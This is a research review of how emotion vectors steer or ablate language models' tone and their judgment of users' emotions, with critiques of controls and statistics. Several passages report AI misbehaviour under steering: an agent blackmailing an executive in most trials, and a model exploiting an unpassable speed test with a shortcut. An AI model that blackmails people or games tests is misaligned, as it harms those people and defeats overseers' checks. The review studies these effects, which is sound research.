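Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B and a new set of 205,200 stories. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. Hong tested steering only on the model's preferences between activities. Adding the vectors associated with preferred activities had made activities more attractive to Claude, with a correlation of 0.85, but the effect was reversed in Llama, with a correlation of −0.96.

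Hong attributes the drop to positive vectors making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average. But the changes were tiny. The "content" vector lowered Llama's Elo scores by 4.6 points, whereas the "blissful" vector raised Claude's by 212. Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but even scaled down by that factor, Claude's increase would be about 59 points.

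The choice of layer may explain some of this weakness. Hong steered one layer about two-thirds of the way through Llama, while in Claude only the middle layers had a strong effect on preferences. The choice of layer would not explain why the sign reversed, so the "He feels" results may not carry over to Llama.

*Gemotions*, a replication in Gemma 4 31B, tested steering on a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an executive. The agent blackmailed the executive in 91 percent of trials when the "calm" vector was subtracted and in 82 percent when it was added. With 100 trials in each condition, the p-value is about 0.06. The effect is in the same direction as in Claude, but the evidence is weak, and the experiment measured blackmail rather than tone or judgment of someone's emotion.

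Jeong reports that steering worked in all nine small models tested, judging success by a rise in activation for the target emotion. The rise ranged from 16 for one emotion vector in Llama 3.2 3B to 7,591 for the same emotion in Gemma 3 1B. Adding a vector almost certainly raises the activation along it, unless the researcher measures activation by running the finished text through the model without steering. Such a rise doesn't show whether the model's tone or its judgment changed.

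### Reply tone and user labels in a text conversation

No text-based study appears to have measured how the same intervention affects both the tone of a chatbot's replies and the emotion it assigns to the user.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) used conversations suited to this question, in which one person seeks support and another responds. The researchers built three empathy vectors from the last token of each response and scored steered replies, 200 per condition, for three kinds of empathy. One kind, interpretation, resembles Jisun's recognition. Both are properties of the reply, not judgments of the user's emotion.

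Sofroniew and colleagues report an exchange in which steering seems to affect both the model's tone and its judgment of the user's emotions. A user wrote that their paintings predicted future events and that they were now scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model disagreed politely and added, "The fear you're feeling is real and worth addressing." When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector at a strength of 0.1, the model swore at the user and wrote partly in capitals. It also called the user "terrified and desperate" and described a mental breakdown.

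The model's tone clearly became frantic, and it attributed a more extreme emotion to the user. But "terrified" may just be a word that frantic replies tend to include. Testing whether the model judged the user to be more afraid would have required asking it to rate the user's fear in a separate branch.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why the tone of a reply can't answer that question. The researchers gave the model a programming task with a speed test that no honest solution could pass. Without steering, the model exploited the test with a shortcut in 30 percent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100 percent, as did subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength. In the example with "calm" subtracted, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In the example with "desperate" added, the researchers found no clear sign of emotion in the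 text. A vector can thus change what a model does without visibly changing its tone, although this experiment didn't test how the model judges anyone's emotions.

The questions from the photograph experiment would be easy to adapt to text. A researcher could steer the model while it reads the message from the user with the new job, then save the processed conversation and continue it in four separate branches. In one branch, the model would reply, and raters would score the tone. In the other three, the researcher would ask the model what the user feels, what the assistant feels, and what a courier who left a parcel next door feels. Suppose the log-odds of "sad" over "happy" rose by 3 for the user and by 2 for the courier. The extra rise of 1 would be evidence that steering had changed how the model judged this user in particular. The tone ratings would show whether its replies had also changed.

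## Removing an emotion direction instead of adding it

Removing a direction tests whether the model relies on it for something it already does, while adding the direction shows only that it can produce an effect. To test judgment, a researcher can use messages from sad people that the unsteered model usually labels correctly. To test tone, she needs replies that already sound sad, which she can get by telling the model to reply sadly.

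### Why a model may not need a direction that steers it

In an invented model, a message produces an activation with a component a along the sadness direction v and a component b along another direction, at right angles to v, that also tracks the writer's sadness. The reply sounds sad if a is above 2, and the model labels the writer "sad" if a + b is above 2.

| Case | a | b | Does the reply sound sad? | Label |
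|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful message | 0 | 0 | No | not sad |
| Cheerful message, v added | 4 | 0 | Yes | sad |
| Sad message | 3 | 3 | Yes | sad |
| Sad message, v removed | 0 | 3 | No | sad |
| Sad message, both directions removed | 0 | 0 | No | not sad |

Adding v changes both tone and judgment, but removing it changes only tone. The label stays the same because b carries the same information. An unchanged label therefore shows only that the model doesn't need v. The model still uses v when it is present, since v supplied half of the total for the sad message.

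The reverse is also possible. If the model answered "sad" only when a and b were both above 2, removing v would stop it from giving that answer, but adding v to a cheerful message would do nothing because b would still be 0.

Removing a direction often reduces a behavior without eliminating it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the fitted direction reduced the behavior under study from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. With a random direction removed, the counts were 19 and 23. Most of these completions, but not all, depended on the fitted direction.

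### Removing emotion directions from a judgment

A random direction can be too weak a control for removal. Activations are much larger along some directions than others, and removing a direction computed from data often takes away more of the activation than removing a random one. Khan and colleagues measured this difference in their two Qwen2.5 models. Their eight emotion directions sum to zero before scaling, so they span at most seven dimensions. Removing the space they span reduced the activations' squared length by 4.66 percent in the smaller model and 8.10 percent in the larger one. Removing a random seven-dimensional space reduced it by only 0.77 percent and 0.35 percent, respectively.

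The researchers therefore also ran a matched test. For each tweet, they removed just enough of the emotion space to change the activations as much as removing a random space did, and repeated this with 50 random spaces. The table shows how accurately the models then classified 600 tweets as positive or negative.

| Removed | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.17% | 87.50% |
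| Random space | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Part of the emotion space, matched in size to the random space | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| The whole emotion space | 77.83% | 77.83% |

The extra losses in the matched test, 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points, amount to about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. Both were significant after correction for eight comparisons, with p-values of 0.0021 and 0.042. The evidence for the larger model is borderline, because a stricter interval that allowed for all eight comparisons included zero (−0.25 to 2.31 points). On sentences from movie reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

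Matching left most of the emotion component in place. The squared length of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the average figures imply that the matched test removed only about 41 percent of the component in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger one. The test therefore shows that the emotion space matters more than a random space for the same amount of disturbance, but it can't show how well the model would do without the emotion space.

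Full removal answers that question, but its random control is far too small. Removing a random subspace takes away a share of the squared length roughly equal to the subspace's share of the dimensions, so the control would need about 42 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger one.

Even a comparison with a perfectly matched random space would not show whether the models need emotion as such. Khan and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from tweets labeled positive and negative, and the emotion space contained 59 percent of that direction's squared length in the smaller model and 57 percent in the larger one. The losses could therefore come from removing information about how pleasant a tweet is, which the task directly requires.

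The removal test in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* is closer to emotion judgment because Qwen3-VL had to choose among six emotions and "neutral" for each face. The researchers edited the image tokens at the layer they had used for steering, removing the five-dimensional space spanned by their six emotion vectors.

| Removed | Accuracy on RAF-DB | Accuracy on AffectNet |
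|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| One emotion vector (average of six tests) | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Half of the component in the emotion space | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| The whole component in the emotion space | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| The whole component in a random five-dimensional space | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Removing half of the component lowered scores by 5.5 points on RAF-DB and 8.5 on AffectNet, less than half of the 17.9 and 20.5 points lost with full removal. If the smaller text models behave the same way, Khan and colleagues' partial removal would understate how much those models depend on the emotion space.

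The random space had the same number of dimensions as the emotion space, but the researchers did not match the size of the change, so some of the difference could come from removing the emotion space having changed the model's activations more. Accuracy alone also doesn't show what kind of errors the model made. Removing the emotion component might have made faces look less expressive to the model, or just made it more willing to answer "neutral". A confusion matrix, along with a test of how well the model answers a question about gender after the same removal, would help separate these explanations from general damage.

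The model still labeled about four in five faces correctly, but it may have relied on the emotion space for more than the other fifth. Both groups removed the space at only one layer, and only from the tokens of the text or image. By that layer, later tokens in the prompt may already contain the emotional information, and the layers above can rebuild some of what was removed. Both effects can keep accuracy high, as can redundancy.

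### Removing the components that write an emotion

In the emotion-circuits study, Wang and colleagues switched off parts of the model that produce an emotion direction, instead of removing the direction itself. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They ranked neurons by how far this addition moved the activation along the emotion direction. They ranked attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the activation's component along that direction fell.

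They then told the model to reply in a given emotion and switched off the highest-ranked neurons or heads in every layer at the last token of the prompt. They measured the effect with an emotion score, which is the sum over layers of the activation's component along the emotion direction.

In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off two to four neurons per layer lowered the score sharply, and switching off more had little further effect. Switching off a few attention heads produced a similar curve. The table shows the drop in score for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged here over the six emotions.

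| Switched off in each layer | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 143 | 0.3 |
| 128 neurons | 632 | 9.8 |
| 1 attention head | 107 | 129 |
| 4 attention heads | 312 | 210 |
| 10 attention heads | 463 | 358 |

Removing random neurons had a negligible effect, but removing random heads from Qwen did not, although the researchers describe the effect of random interventions as negligible. Removing a single random head per layer lowered Qwen's score more than removing the highest-ranked head did on average. With ten heads per layer, random removal produced 77 percent of the fall that targeted removal did. The Qwen results are therefore much better evidence for a small group of emotion neurons than for a small group of emotion heads.

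The neuron result also needs careful interpretation. The researchers chose these neurons because they write along the emotion direction, so switching them off should lower the component along that direction almost by definition. Random neurons are a weak control because many are barely active, and switching those off changes little. Neurons that write equally large vectors in other directions would be a stronger control.

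More importantly for tone, the emotion score measures the model's activations, not its text. Wang and colleagues did not score the replies in these removal experiments, so the results don't show that a model told to sound angry would sound less angry without these neurons. To test this, a researcher would have to keep the neurons switched off throughout the reply, because each new token can draw on the instruction again, and then ask raters how the reply sounds.

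### Recognition and resonance in empathetic replies

After removing the directions, Jisun scored the text separately for recognition and resonance, the two qualities of an empathetic reply. The directions came from labeled peer-support exchanges, with 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring examples for each quality.

Both qualities were easy to decode. The affective score measures a reply's emotional warmth, and the cognitive score measures how much understanding it communicates. The table's decoding gap is the distance, in standard deviations, between high- and low-scoring exchanges along the direction, after Jisun subtracted what a separate text-embedding model could predict from the wording.

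| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding gap, recognition | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Decoding gap, resonance | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Resonance added: change in affective score (scale 0 to 2) | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| Recognition removed: change in cognitive score (scale 1 to 7) | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.03 |
| Resonance removed: change in cognitive score (scale 1 to 7) | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

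A classifier scored the additions and GPT-4o scored the removals, which the table compares with the average for five random directions.

Adding resonance closed only 26 percent of the gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts in Qwen, 8 percent in Llama and 4 percent in Gemma. One possible reason is that 40 of the 50 test prompts were emotional, so many replies were already warm and had little room to improve. Low strength doesn't explain the result in Gemma, because when Jisun tried up to three times the usual strength, the text changed a great deal but the affective score rose by at most 0.04.

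Adding the recognition direction rewrote the replies too, but adding random directions of the same length rewrote them about as much, so the amount of new text was due to the direction's length, not what it represented.

#### What the null results rule out

To remove an emotion direction, Jisun took the direction from its best layer and projected it out at every layer and token, so later layers couldn't restore it. This assumes the direction means the same thing throughout the network, which is doubtful for a direction from one of the last layers, such as layer 40 in Gemma.

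In Llama and Qwen, removing the emotion direction gave scores close to those from removing random directions. These tests used only 15 prompts, enough to detect a change of about one point or more on the seven-point scale, so they rule out a large effect but could easily have missed a fall of half a point.

#### The exception in Gemma

When Jisun repeated the Gemma recognition test with 50 prompts, the cognitive score fell by 0.40 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.51), compared with 0.53 in the earlier test. The drop is clearly distinguishable from zero but smaller than the one-point change Jisun treats as practically important. The affective score from GPT-4o fell by 0.24.

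Removing recognition also shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o gave longer replies higher scores. After adjustment for length and for differences between prompts, the cognitive score fell by only 0.13, with an interval that included zero, and the affective score no longer fell.

The EPITOME classifier, trained on the same kind of labeled exchanges, gave a different result. Its cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, a drop about as large as the gap between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. This classifier processes only the first 64 tokens of a reply, so length should affect its scores less, and adjusting for length left the fall almost unchanged at 0.19 (interval 0.03 to 0.35). A second adjustment method gave a fall of 0.22 but a p-value of 0.06. Both methods rely on extrapolation, because nearly every reply became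 shorter. Cutting all replies to the same number of words before scoring them would be a more direct check.

The classifier's affective scores stayed at their ceiling, so the removal appears to have reduced understanding without reducing warmth. But if Gemma's replies were much warmer than the top score requires, they could have lost some warmth and still received it. On 617 test items, the classifier never chose the middle of its three levels for cognitive scores, so it may detect only a large loss of understanding.

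The recognition and resonance directions are also hard to separate in Gemma because they are partly opposed. Projection removes a component whether it is positive or negative, so removing the recognition direction also removes part of the component along resonance.

Adding the recognition direction to Gemma produced no measurable change, but removing it did. This could mean that a reply depends on this direction together with something else. A simpler explanation is that adding it had an effect too small for the classifier to detect. When Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that differed in how specifically they showed understanding, the classifier did not reliably score the better reply higher.

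Six volunteers compared pairs of replies written to differ in warmth. They chose the warmer reply in only 23 of the 42 comparisons where they made a choice, so their ratings of steered replies are uninformative. Also, after removing the recognition direction, nobody asked the model what the user was feeling.

### Why removal at the last layer can fail

Removal can also fail because of the geometry of the activations. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out exactly what removal does after the last layer, where only a rescaling and the conversion to word scores remain. Apart from a positive factor that doesn't affect which word wins, each word's logit changes as follows:

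logit(w) ← logit(w) − s·√d·cos(h, v)·f(w)

Here d is the number of dimensions, f(w) measures how strongly the direction favors the word w, and s is the strength of the removal, with s = 1 for ordinary removal. Removal always shifts the scores of the same words, and the cosine between the activation and the direction determines by how much.

The difficulty is that last-layer activations don't scatter around zero. They cluster around a shared average far from it, and an emotion direction can overlap with that average. In an invented two-dimensional case, neutral texts have an average activation of (10, 0) and sad texts (7, 4). The difference is (−3, 4), so the direction of length 1 is v = (−0.6, 0.8). The components along v are:

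neutral: 10 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −6

sad: 7 × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = −1

Removing v therefore barely changes the sad texts and greatly changes the neutral ones, the opposite of what the researcher intended. To fix this, Dang and Ngo first remove the shared average from the direction. In this example, that leaves (0, 1). Neutral texts have a component of 0 along this direction, and sad texts have a component of 4.

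When the change in the logits is larger than the normal spread between words, the same few words score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive. In Gemma-2-9B, this happened to half of the outputs when Dang and Ngo removed a direction for refusing requests. After they corrected the direction, it happened to 1 percent.

Jisun's exception came from the same model and a late-layer direction. The replies stayed coherent but got shorter, and the direction's overlap with the shared average could have contributed to this. Comparison with random directions would not reveal such an effect, because random directions hardly overlap with the average. Computing the overlap for the recognition direction would be an easy check.

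#### Four emotions at the last layer

Dang and Ngo also tested directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid in eight models. At s = 1, a judge's rating of the emotion in the text changed by only 2.9 points on average. At s = 3, the corrected method removed 60 percent of the emotion's words but lowered the judge's rating by only 19 points. It also substantially rewrote 53 to 62 percent of answers to unrelated requests. A strength of 3 reverses the component instead of removing it, turning a value of 4 into −8.

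Removing an emotion's direction can leave the emotion in the text, as happened with anger. The tokens that the anger direction promoted most were closing quotation marks, as in shouted dialogue. Removing it moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration, so a count of angry words or exclamations could fall while readers still found the text angry.

Dang and Ngo could predict the weak result before generating any text. They calculated that ordinary removal, even with the corrected directions, would change the most probable next word only 5 to 15 percent of the time on emotional texts. A researcher who finds no change in tone should report this percentage, because a low value means the removal hardly affected the model's choice of words.

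For judgment, a null result at the last layer is even less informative, because removing the direction there can only make some words more or less likely. If the model still labels a user "sad", removal didn't lower that word's probability enough to change the answer. This doesn't show whether the model used the direction in earlier layers to work out what the user felt. Dang and Ngo's formula doesn't apply in those layers, where later computation can alter the effect of removal.

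### Testing tone and judgment with the same removal

None of these experiments measured how removing one direction affects both the tone of a model's replies and its judgment of a user's emotion. A researcher could test this by giving a model messages from sad users and removing the sadness direction from its activations at every layer, using a direction computed for that layer. She would tell the model to reply sadly and have raters score the tone, then separately ask the model what the user feels. Both tests would need random spaces as controls, chosen so that removing them changes the activations by the same amount.

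If the replies stopped sounding sad but the labels stayed correct, she would still have to check whether the model had another source of the same information. She could train a new probe on the activations left after removal. If the probe could still identify sad users, the model might be relying on the remaining information, so she could remove the directions the probe used and test the labels again. If the labels then failed but matched random removal left them intact, the model would have managed without the original direction only because it had this other source.
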